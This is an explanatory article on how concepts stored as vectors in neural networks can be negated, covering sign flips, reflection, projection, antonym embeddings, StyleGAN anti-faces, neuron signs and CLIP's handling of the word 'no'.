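# Negation and "opposite of" operations in neural networks, and what they show about learned representations

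## What are the ways to negate a concept stored as a vector?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. It represents each word, sentence or picture it receives as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A vector can be pictured as a point in space, or as an arrow to that point from the origin, where all the numbers are zero. Related things tend to have vectors in related places, and vectors obey simple arithmetic, so one way to negate a concept is to put a minus sign before its vector, in the hope that negating "hot" gives the vector for "cold". Researchers have tried this and several subtler methods on word vectors, image generators and language models, for purposes ranging from better document search to making a chatbot less likely to give harmful answers. The result is often neither the opposite of the concept nor its absence.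 Much of the problem can be seen with two-dimensional vectors, without a real network.

### Embeddings, activations and directions

An embedding is the vector a network uses to represent a word, a sentence or an image. As the network processes an input, it also computes a new vector, called an activation, at each of its layers (the successive stages of its computation). Embeddings and activations usually have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A direction is a line in the space of these vectors along which one property, such as sentiment or grammatical gender, varies.

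The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, and its best-known evidence comes from word embeddings. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the vector from "king" to "queen", so adding it to "king" gives a point near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis from this observation. The early support was mixed. GloVe, a popular set of word embeddings, solved 75% of such analogies in one evaluation but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

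The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, but some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a counterexample. The weak form covers only some concepts, which makes it very hard to refute, since any failure can count as a concept it never covered. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) also distinguishes three meanings of "linear": the differences between paired words run parallel, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations) can recover the concept, or adding a vector changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone. A concept can be linear in one of these senses but not another. As Lee and colleagues stress, a probe may read a property that the rest of the network does not use. Pushing activations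 along the probe's direction then need not change the output.

Researchers mostly use cosine similarity to compare the directions of two vectors. They multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate, add up the products, and divide by both lengths so that only direction affects the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in exactly opposite directions.

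Suppose a space has two coordinates, with hot = (10, 3) and cold = (10, −3). The first coordinate represents everything the two words share, including that they are English adjectives, concern temperature, and appear in sentences about soup and weather. The second represents the temperature each word describes. The cosine of hot and cold is (100 − 9)/109, or 0.83, so the two vectors point in similar directions. This is because opposites differ in one respect and are alike in almost every other. The mean of the two vectors is (10, 0).

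### "Not hot" and "the opposite of hot"

Ordinary language has more than one kind of negation, so negating a concept vector can also mean more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Negation* (2015) describes a distinction between contradictories and contraries that goes back to Aristotle. "The soup is hot" and "the soup is not hot" are contradictories, because exactly one of them is true. "The soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" are contraries, because they cannot both be true but are both false if the soup is lukewarm. A statement has only one contradictory, apart from differences in wording, but it may have several contraries. For example, "no cat detests every dog" and "there is no dog that every cat detests" are different claims, and both are contraries of "every cat detests every dog".

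A vector is a single point. It can represent "cold", the contrary of "hot", because cold is one place on the temperature scale. "Not hot" covers everything else, including cold, cool, lukewarm and, on the strictest logical reading, things with no temperature at all, such as the number seven. No single point matches a region of that size, so any operation that returns one vector for "not hot" can only return a representative point. Using the contrary instead is not always possible, because many concepts lack one. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a text is about an animal, which has no natural contrast in the way that male has female.

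Speakers rarely use "not" in the strict sense. "Not happy" tends to convey "rather unhappy", while "not sad" does not usually convey "happy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this asymmetry to politeness. "Not" also tends to keep the topic the same. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, argued that "not red" should lie close to other colours, and proposed splitting a word's vector into a domain (colour) and a value (red). Negation then keeps the domain, reverses the value and shrinks it by some factor between 0 and 1, because "good" is more positive than "not bad". With a factor of one half, "not hot" in the two-dimensional example is (10, −1.5), which is cool rather than cold, and "not not hot" is (10, 0.75), which is faintly warm. This is close to how people talk, but the method requires knowing beforehand which coordinates represent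 the domain and which represent the value, and a trained network's coordinates are not labelled this way.

### Four operations on one vector

The crudest way to negate a vector is the sign flip, which multiplies it by minus one. This turns hot, (10, 3), into (−10, −3). The result has a cosine of −1 with hot and −0.83 with cold, so it points almost as far away from cold as from hot. The flip turns the temperature part of hot, (0, 3), into (0, −3), which matches cold. But it also turns the much larger part that hot shares with cold, (10, 0), into (−10, 0), when that part should stay the same. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) generalizes this picture by describing a network's internal vector as a sum of concept vectors, *h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ. Flipping the sign of *h* reverses every term. For a real word, those terms would include whatever marks it as an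 adjective, as English, or as a common word, none of which should be reversed to get the opposite of "hot".

Reflection about the mean fixes this. It subtracts the mean *m* from a vector *v*, changes the sign, and adds the mean back, giving 2*m* − *v*. The mean of hot and cold is (10, 0), so reflecting hot gives (20, 0) − (10, 3) = (10, −3), which is exactly cold. This depends on using the right mean. If the mean of a whole vocabulary were (4, 0), reflecting hot about it would give (−2, −3) instead. Reflection also reverses every way a word differs from the mean, so if "hot" were more informal than "cold", its reflection would be more formal than the average of the two by the same amount.

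Subtraction moves the vector a fixed distance against a direction. A common way to find the direction is the difference in means, which is the average vector of one group minus the average vector of another. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this method in *The Geometry of Truth* on a language model's activations for true and false statements. With one word in each group, hot at (10, 3) and cold at (10, −3), the difference is (0, 6). Subtracting that from hot gives cold. Subtracting twice as much, (0, 12), gives (10, −9), which is three times as far from the midpoint between hot and cold as cold is. Engineers also add vectors to activations, or subtract them, to change a model's behaviour, and these are called steering vectors. Plain addition is the most popular way to apply them, according to Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation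 Engineering for Large Language Models*.

A direction can be slightly wrong even when it separates the two groups perfectly. Marks and Tegmark show with a constructed example that logistic regression, the usual method for training a probe, tilts its direction to avoid interference from other properties. Subtracting a tilted vector, (2, 6), from hot gives (8, −3). The temperature is right, but the subtraction has also changed another property.

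Finally, projection sets the component along a direction to zero or to some other fixed value. The formula for setting it to zero along a direction *d* is *v* − (*v*·*d* / *d*·*d*) *d*, where the dot is the same sum of products used in the cosine. If *v* is hot and *d* is (0, 6), the fraction is 18/36, so subtracting (0, 3) gives (10, 0). This point is neither hot nor cold, and its cosine with each is 0.96. It could mean "lukewarm" or "temperature unspecified", which are different ideas that share one point in this example.

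| Operation on hot = (10, 3) | Result | Cosine with hot | Cosine with cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | (−10, −3) | −1.00 | −0.83 |
| Reflection about the mean | (10, −3) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction of (0, 6) | (10, −3) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction of (0, 12) | (10, −9) | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Projection | (10, 0) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Projection has been used as a model of "not" for longer than the other methods. Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, introduced it for search, where a user may want only one sense of an ambiguous word. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) gives the example of "rock NOT music", where projecting "music" out of "rock" leaves the part of "rock" unrelated to music, including the geological sense. The method works well when the unwanted sense is a separate component of the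 word's meaning. It works less well on words that share most of their meaning, which is why *Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2021) rejects it as a full account of "not". Apples and oranges, for example, have too much in common for their vectors to be at right angles, and so do hot and cold. Projecting the whole word "hot" out of "cold", rather than the temperature direction alone, gives about (1.7, −5.5). This removes most of what made "cold" a word about temperature, and the cosine with the original "cold" drops to 0.55.

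Reflection and a well-chosen subtraction give the same result for hot but different results for other inputs. Let lukewarm be (10, 1). Reflection about (10, 0) sends it to (10, −1), which is slightly cool, while subtracting (0, 6) sends it to (10, −5), which is colder than cold. Projection sends both lukewarm and hot to (10, 0), and is the only one of the four operations that erases the difference between them.

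### Zero point, step size and destination

The sign flip failed above because the origin was in the wrong place, and for some vectors no choice of origin is the right one. A language model keeps a vector for every word it might output, and scores each word by multiplying that vector with a vector for the text so far. Adding the same constant vector to all the output-word vectors changes every score by the same amount. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores, so the predictions stay the same. Park and colleagues conclude that training does not fix the origin of this space. For example, shifting hot and cold by (−10, 0) moves them to (0, 3) and (0, −3). Their cosine goes from 0.83 to −1, and the sign flip of hot is now cold. Two models could therefore behave identically even though −hot equals cold in only one of them. The shift doesn't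 change the differences between vectors. It also doesn't change cosine similarity if one first subtracts the mean from all the vectors, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*.

The zero point also matters for projection. Suppose every vector's temperature component were five units higher, with hot at (10, 8) and cold at (10, 2). Setting that component to zero would give (10, 0), which is colder than cold, while setting it to its average of 5 would give the midpoint between hot and cold.

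Step size matters only for subtraction. Doubling the vector (0, 6) to (0, 12) makes subtraction overshoot, but projection still ends at (10, 0) because it ignores the vector's length. Yao and colleagues point out that a well-known study of refusal in chatbots by Arditi and colleagues used the same vector both ways, adding it at full length in one experiment and projecting it out in another. Both interventions worked, but they rest on different assumptions about what the vector is. One way to choose a sensible step size is to base it on the data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) scales its steering vectors so that a strength of 1 equals the distance between the averages of the two classes, which in the example gives a step of (0, 6). Even a well-scaled step fits only the average case, as the lukewarm example showed.

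Negating a concept can move a vector off-distribution, to a region where a network's inputs or activations do not normally fall. In the example, this is true of (−10, −3), which is on the far side of the origin from both words. It is probably true of (10, −9) too, unless the language has a word for something three times as cold as "cold". The arithmetic gives no sign of this. A program that looks up the nearest word will return one however far away it is, and the later layers of a network will process any vector they receive. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), these layers then have to process representations that did not occur in training, which may explain why strong steering can produce incoherent text. Too small a step leaves the behaviour unchanged, and the right size may vary from one input to the next.

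Researchers who switch off parts of a network to see what they do also have to choose a neutral value for the activations. Zero, the obvious choice, is arbitrary for the network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers the average activation, which keeps the model closer to its usual range. But in image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting activations to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. A likely reason is that many units in such networks output exactly zero on ordinary inputs, so zero is within their usual range. Researchers therefore have to find the neutral value by experiment for each network.

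Some concepts are represented in a form that does not allow negative values. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many directions, called features, each with a strength of zero or more. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge can be strong, weak or absent, but not negative. Wehner and colleagues report that this causes problems when researchers try to break steering vectors down into such features, because the vectors contain negative amounts that a sparse autoencoder cannot represent.

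When concepts lie on a circle, their mean is off-distribution because it falls in the empty centre. Reflecting a concept through that centre can still work. If the twelve months are evenly spaced, reflection maps January to July, which is a reasonable opposite. But if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced, it maps Monday to a point halfway between Thursday and Friday, which doesn't correspond to any day.

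## Does every concept have an opposite vector?

### Why antonyms have similar vectors

The invented vectors for hot and cold had a cosine of 0.83, and the vectors of real antonyms are similar too. A network learns about a word from the words that occur near it, and opposites occur near the same words. For example, people write about both happy days and sad days. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) call it a paradox that words with opposite meanings have similar vectors.

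*A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) compared antonym and synonym pairs from a standard English dataset, using embeddings from word2vec (Mikolov et al., 2013), GloVe and three newer models. As a control, Luisto shuffled the words in each list to make random pairs. The cosines of antonym pairs had much the same spread as those of synonym pairs, and the cosines of the two sets of random pairs were also similarly spread. A high cosine therefore doesn't show whether two words are synonyms or antonyms.

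Cosine similarity does not separate synonyms from antonyms any better in the later layers of a language model. Diera and Scherp compared the two in three models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. In all three, the cosines for synonyms and antonyms became almost the same after the embedding layer, though a slight difference returned at Llama's final layer.

Yet the models do distinguish opposites. Diera and Scherp put pairs of words into short sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad", and trained a probe to sort the resulting activations into five classes: synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words. No word appeared in both the training and test sets. At its best layer in Llama, the probe correctly classified 98% of antonym pairs but only 74% of synonym pairs. In the smallest model the figures were 68% and 49%, well above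 the 20% expected from guessing. But each input contained both words, so the probe does not provide a way to get from the vector for "happy" to the vector for "sad".

If one direction turned any word into its opposite, every concept would have an opposite vector, but Luisto's results count against such a direction. A linear classifier that saw only the difference between two words' vectors told antonyms from synonyms with 47% to 52% accuracy on new words, which is about chance. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, reached 64% to 85%. The linear classifier failed partly because antonym differences run both ways. If hot minus cold is one, so is cold minus hot, and no direction can point towards both. Earlier research that Luisto cites also suggests that antonyms agree on most dimensions and differ on a few, which vary from pair to pair. Hot and cold differ in temperature,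 for example, while rich and poor differ in wealth, so one must choose which property to reverse before finding a word's opposite.

### The empty side of the space

The sign flip requires no such choice, but with word2vec there may be no words near the flipped vector. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that word2vec embeddings all point in roughly the same direction from the origin, a pattern they called a narrow cone and traced to the way word2vec learns.

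During training, word2vec keeps two vectors for each word, a word vector *w* and a context vector *c*. Whenever two words occur near each other in the text, the training program pulls the word vector of one towards the context vector of the other. It also draws a few words at random, called negative samples, and pushes the word vector away from their context vectors. With *S* negative samples, the change to *w* is proportional to

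(1 − σ)*c* − σ₁*c*₁ − σ₂*c*₂ − … − σ*ₛcₛ*

where each σ is the model's current estimate of the probability that the pair is a real one. Early in training every σ is close to 0.5. With five negative samples, the word vector then receives one pull of strength 0.5 and five pushes of strength 0.5. Since the pushes come from random words, they drive word vectors away from context vectors in general, and the two sets separate. Only later do the forces balance. For the word "tuesday", Mimno and Thompson measured an average pull of 0.693 and an average push of 0.138, and five such pushes add up to 0.69.

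Mimno and Thompson trained vectors for about 70,000 words on text from Wikipedia, then sampled 400 of them, from very common to rare. All 400 had a large positive inner product with the mean vector, while the context vectors pointed the opposite way. To check the cause, they varied the number of negative samples from 1 to 15 and trained ten models at each setting. With more negative samples, the word vectors lined up more strongly with their mean. Flipping the sign of any word's vector therefore moves it towards the region that held the context vectors, which engineers usually delete after training.

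*How to interpret negative similarity in word2vec* (Lindgren, 2019), a question on the forum of Gensim, a software library for word vectors, describes a model trained on Reddit posts that included emoji. The burger emoji had sensible nearest neighbours, such as fries (cosine 0.90) and pizza (0.84). When the unicorn emoji's vector was negated, its nearest neighbour was a basketball, with a cosine of −0.086, followed by a loudspeaker and an American football. A negative cosine means an angle of more than 90 degrees, so even the nearest item was about 95 degrees from the negated vector.

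Flipping a vector only changes the sign of its cosines, so the basketball's cosine with the unicorn was +0.086, the lowest in the vocabulary. No item had a negative cosine with the unicorn. Gordon Mohr, who answered the question, gave the same explanation and suggested that negative sampling had pushed the vectors to one side. The search had listed the items least similar to a unicorn, and neither a basketball nor a loudspeaker is its opposite. An item near the edge of the cone may also be a hub that comes up for many other negated words.

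GloVe vectors don't form the narrow cone, so the pattern is not inevitable. Instead, the vectors of common words tend to point away from those of rare words. Flipping a common word's vector should therefore move it towards rare words, a change in frequency rather than meaning.

Subtracting the mean from all word2vec vectors would put the origin among the words, but it would not separate antonyms. Mimno and Thompson tried this and compared the vectors' similarities with human judgements on two standard tests. The correlation changed from 0.283 to 0.271 on one and from 0.556 to 0.575 on the other. Since the pattern of similarities barely changed, "hot" and "cold" should still be close together afterwards. Reflecting "hot" about the mean would therefore still reverse its topic as well as its temperature.

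### Faces and anti-faces

Reflection works much better in StyleGAN, an image generator that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained on photographs of faces. In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes images while a second network learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images more convincing.

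StyleGAN begins with 512 random numbers. A first network, the mapping network, turns them into a vector *w*, and a second network draws a face from *w*. Averaging *w* over many random inputs gives a mean vector, *w̄*, which produces an ordinary-looking average face. Karras and colleagues then move other faces towards or away from it with the formula

*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*)

When ψ is 1, the face doesn't change. Values between 0 and 1 make it more average, which improves typical image quality but reduces variety. At 0, every face becomes the average face. When ψ is −1, the formula gives 2*w̄* − *w*, the same reflection about the mean as in the temperature example.

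The reflected vector produces a recognizable face, which Karras and colleagues call an "anti-face". The direction the person looks often reverses, along with their age, gender, colouring, hair length and whether they wear glasses. Karras and colleagues gave only a few example faces and did not count how often each property changed, so the result shows that coherent opposites are possible, but not how reliable they are.

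Reflection works here partly because the zero point is the mean of the training photographs. These all showed faces, which a program had cropped and aligned, so the mean contains what they share, such as two eyes, a nose and a head in the middle of the frame. Reflection keeps these features and reverses only how a face differs from the average. The equivalent zero point for "hot" would be the mean of the temperature words alone.

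Training also straightens the space of *w*. The random numbers at the start must follow a fixed distribution, and every likely combination of them has to produce a plausible face. Suppose the photographs included no men with long hair. The generator could not use one direction for masculinity and another for hair length, because some random inputs would then produce long-haired men. It would have to bend the space to avoid producing them. The mapping network can undo this bending, because *w* need not follow any fixed distribution. Karras and colleagues tested how well flat boundaries could separate faces by 40 properties, on a scale where 1 is perfect and higher is worse. The input space of a traditional generator scored 10.8, and the space of *w* scored 3.8.

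Finally, the second network, the generator, draws a new image from any vector, whereas a word search can only return existing words. The generator was trained to draw faces, but Karras and colleagues note that the space of *w* may contain regions that the mapping network never reaches and that the generator draws badly, even between the vectors of two ordinary faces. A reflected vector could land in one of these regions.

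An anti-face is also an opposite only relative to the training photographs. If age varied along a straight line, reflection would turn a 40-year-old into a 20-year-old if the average face looked 30, but into a 60-year-old if it looked 50. Gaze direction is simpler because the training set included a mirrored copy of each photograph. Faces looked left as often as right, so the average looks forward and reflection turns a leftward gaze into a rightward one, and vice versa. If most people in the photographs wore no glasses, however, the average would be close to a face without them, and reflection should remove glasses more reliably than it adds them.

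### Axes between pairs of opposites

Researchers can build a separate axis for each kind of opposition in a language model, even though the model has no average word comparable to the average face. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) built 28 such axes, including kind–cruel, soft–hard and foolish–wise, from the embeddings of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For each axis, they took ten pairs of antonyms with related meanings, such as good–bad and great–awful. They subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, which cancels whatever the two words share, then scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them.

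Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the axes matched human judgement by comparing the positions of 301 words with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the axis, which is good agreement for judgements as subjective as whether winter is kind or cruel. Many concepts therefore have an opposite in these embeddings, in the sense that they sit at one end of a line with a meaningful word at the other.

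The axes are correlated, however. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that when people rate words on dozens of scales, three dimensions account for most of the variation: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in the embeddings, where three dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across all 28 axes. If the axes had been unrelated, three dimensions would have accounted for about 11%.

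Moving a word a distance *s* towards its opposite along one axis also moves it along a second axis, by *s* times the cosine between the two. Many pairs of axes had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, so a step of 1 along the first axis can move the word up to 0.3 along the second. To test whether such movements affected the model's answers, Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a word's embedding by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call winter kind. Across all pairs of axes, the side effects grew in proportion to the cosine. They reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, and were smaller but still clear in the larger ones.

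An engineer could reduce these side effects by rescaling the space so that the axes are closer to perpendicular, as Park and colleagues proposed in 2023. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied that method, the match with human ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that much of the overlap is part of what the words mean, because people do associate softness with kindness, and a model that separates the two completely loses some of that meaning. This reading is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to move "winter" toward "ugly" without also moving it toward "cruel". The experiment moved only the input embeddings, so it doesn't show how the axes relate to each other in later layers.

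### Concepts with one side, two sides or a circle

Kozlowski and colleagues chose axes that have familiar words at both ends. Park and colleagues pointed out that "animal" has no word at the other end. In their representation, words for animals have roughly the same positive component along the animal direction, and other words have a component near zero. Suppose these values are 1 and 0. A sign flip gives "dog" a component of −1, where there are no words. Reflection about the mean also fails. If one word in twenty is an animal, the mean is 0.05, so reflection sends "dog" to −0.9 and "table" to 0.1. This leaves "table" close to the other non-animal words but puts "dog" far below them. Projection to zero gives the right answer, because zero means absence for a one-sided concept like this.

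For "hot" and "cold", projection to zero gave a point midway between the two, because temperature is two-sided. The same arithmetic can therefore remove one concept but only neutralize another. The vector alone doesn't show which kind of concept it represents, so a researcher has to check where other words lie along its direction, especially whether any lie on the negative side.

Some categories have several members, none of which is the opposite of another. According to the summary in Diera and Scherp, Park and colleagues found that the members of a category form the corners of a shape such as a triangle. If mammal, bird and fish are the corners of a triangle centred on the origin, their vectors add up to zero, so the sign flip of bird is mammal plus fish. This point is outside the triangle, equally far from mammal and fish, and twice as far from the origin as their midpoint. It does not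 represent any kind of animal, though it might suggest "not a bird".

Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so projection can cause problems here too. Suppose Monday is at the rightmost point of the circle. Setting the vertical coordinate to zero would leave Monday in place but move Tuesday and Sunday to the same point, since one is as far above the horizontal line as the other is below it. Removing the day entirely requires projecting out both dimensions.

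A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish work on how models function internally, argues that such features can still be linear in the sense that matters most. In this sense, adding two vectors combines their features, and lengthening a vector strengthens its feature. This definition gives a meaning to doubling or halving a vector but not to negating it, so a network could be perfectly linear in this sense and still not use the negative side of most of its directions.

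A network may even use the negative side of a concept's direction for something unrelated. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. When each feature was active only rarely, the networks often stored two features on the same line, pointing in opposite directions, as an "antipodal pair".

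Let feature A be +1 on such a line and feature B be −1. To read A, the network replaces negative values with zero. To read B, it reverses the sign first. If only A is active, the value is 1, which reads as 1 for A and 0 for B. If both are active, they cancel and the network loses both, but this matters little if it seldom happens. Flipping the sign of A produces B, but in these experiments A and B were unrelated by design, so the "opposite" of a feature was whichever one ended up at the other end of its line.

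Opposites such as hot and cold are good candidates for opposite ends of a line because they rarely describe the same thing. But any two features that rarely occur together, such as recipes and computer code, are also good candidates. This arrangement alone therefore doesn't show that the network treats two features as opposites.

Sparse autoencoders give every feature a strength of zero or more, so they have to represent a two-sided contrast such as temperature as two separate features, one for hot and one for cold. They would do this even if the network represented hot and cold as opposite directions, so the split is not evidence that the network's concepts lack opposite vectors.

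The public website Neuronpedia lists the words and word fragments that each such feature makes a model more or less likely to produce, so it also shows what the reversed feature would promote. One feature promotes "cleaner", "linen", "clean" and the ending "liness". The ten items it suppresses most are fragments such as "yip", "sson" and "uld", not the words like "dirty" and "filthy" that we would expect if its reverse meant dirtiness. Its effect on "yip" is −0.96 and its effect on "liness" is +0.95, so reversing the feature would promote "yip" about as strongly as the original promotes "liness". A second feature promotes "neat" and "tidy" and also mostly suppresses unrelated fragments. These examples show that a feature with an obvious opposite in English need not have one in the model, but two examples cannot establish how common this is, and the lists cover only a feature's direct effect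 on the output, not its effect through later layers.

### The two signs of a neuron

Neurons are part of the network itself, unlike sparse autoencoder features, which come from a separate tool. A neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, for each piece of text the model processes. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the model's internal activations. If the number is negative, the neuron adds the same vector in reverse. The network therefore performs its own sign flip, and researchers can examine what purpose the flip serves.

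Many older networks replaced negative activations with zero, so their neurons could not output negative values. Most recent language models instead use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers. The first, called the gate, determines whether the neuron has much effect. The second can be positive or negative, and it determines the sign of the result when the gate is open.

A minus sign on a neuron has no meaning by itself, much as the origin has none in the space of output words. Reversing both the weights that compute the second number and the neuron's fixed vector would leave the model's behavior unchanged, because the two changes cancel.

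*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1. One neuron promotes the word "John" in questions about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so only through negative activations, because its gate is closed whenever the number it multiplies is positive. Anyone who interpreted the neuron's fixed vector without reversing it would study the direction that the model hardly uses. The reversed vector means "John", and there is no sign that the original means anything like the opposite of John.

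Other neurons affect the model's output through both positive and negative activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that the neurons in a Qwen model have most of their influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activations. Setting the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero for each piece of text raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Strongly negative activations are therefore part of how the model normally works, and a researcher who reads only the positive ones will miss much of what a neuron does.

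Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) deals with this by treating each neuron as having two "poles", one for each sign, and describing them separately. In preliminary checks of another Qwen model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. Shone and Dunlap used a different method and got a compatible result. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time.

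Researchers disagree about how far these results make whole networks understandable. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In the same report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each piece of text, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

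Even if the 90% figure is right, a neuron's two poles may not be opposites. A neuron that promoted "hot" at one pole and "cold" at the other would count as having two clean poles, but so would one that promoted "hot" at one pole and the names of rivers at the other. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare each neuron's two poles, as well as check that each pole has a single function.

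## Why do image-text models overlook the word "no"?

### One score for each image and caption

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches pictures with text. Its image encoder and text encoder are neural networks that turn pictures and captions into vectors in the same space. All the vectors have length 1, so the dot product of a picture's vector and a caption's vector equals their cosine similarity. CLIP uses this number to score how well the caption fits the picture. To search a photo collection, a program computes the query's vector and returns the images with the highest scores. This works well for "a yellow coat", but Kang, Song and colleagues point out in *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) that a search for "not a yellow coat" also returns yellow coats.

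CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images through contrastive training. In each batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs, the training program scores every image against every caption, then adjusts both encoders so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with the others. The word "no" seldom helps with this. If a photo is captioned "a kitchen with no people" and the other captions in the batch are about beaches and birthday cakes, the word "kitchen" is enough to pick out the photo. "No" would matter only if the batch also contained a similar kitchen with people in it. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, note that such contrasts rarely occur within one batch, so a model can do well in training by treating each caption as an unordered bag of words.

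Captions also usually describe what is in a picture, not what is missing. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation. Even those few can mislead the model, because a caption like "an image without a turtle" is true of almost every picture in a batch, but contrastive training treats all but one as mismatches. Kang and colleagues had this problem when they wrote negated captions for their own training data, and avoided it by also naming something that was in the picture.

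### NegBench and affirmation bias

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) measured the problem using NegBench, a set of about 79,000 test examples made from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. For each photograph, they chose one object that was present and one that was absent but often appears in similar scenes. They used templates to write captions about both objects, and a language model reworded the captions.

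In NegBench's retrieval task, the query is an ordinary caption plus a statement about something absent, such as "there's no fork". The model succeeds if the right image is among its top five results. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, CLIP's success rate fell from 54.8% with ordinary captions to 48.0% with negated ones. The drop is modest because the rest of the caption still describes the image. The drops were larger on artificial pairs of images that differed in only one object, reaching 18 percentage points for ConCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned (trained further) to handle negation, and 23 points for NegCLIP, a version fine-tuned to be more sensitive to word order.

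In the multiple-choice task, the model must pick the correct caption from four. CLIP got 39% right on COCO, where guessing would give 25%, and most of the other models did worse. On VOC2007, another photograph collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative, but only 3% of the time when it was negated.

A score so far below chance means that something steers the model towards wrong answers. In one question, the photo contains a motorbike but no person, so the correct caption is "There is no person in this image." One of the wrong captions states that the image does not feature a motorbike. A model that ignores "no" and "not" will match the correct caption with pictures of people and the wrong one with pictures of motorbikes, so it will choose the wrong one. Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency to treat negated statements as affirmative "affirmation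 bias."

The bias is only partial. A model that ignored "not" completely could not tell "this image includes a motorbike" from "this image does not include a motorbike", and would struggle to reach 82% on the affirmative questions. "Not" probably lowers a caption's score slightly, but not enough to outweigh the match between the image and the object the caption names.

Alhamoud and colleagues compared versions of CLIP whose image encoders had from 86 million to 632 million weights, and found that the larger versions did no better on the multiple-choice task. They also asked two medical models to choose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity" for X-rays. One model performed 15.8% worse than on a control task without negation, and the other 33.2% worse.

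To look for a cause, Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each of several objects and plotted the embeddings in the two dimensions along which they varied most. For CLIP and NegCLIP, the affirmative and negated captions overlapped. ConCLIP separated them but put all the negated captions near a single point, so "no cat" and "no car" had almost the same embedding. An encoder trained only on text separated the captions both by object and by whether they were negated.

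### How CLIP's text encoder represents "no"

Two sets of points can overlap in a two-dimensional plot and still be far apart in the hundreds of dimensions the plot leaves out. An earlier study by Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, found that CLIP's text encoder does process "no". In their test, CLIP had to choose between captions such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". It got about 69% right, where guessing would give 50%.

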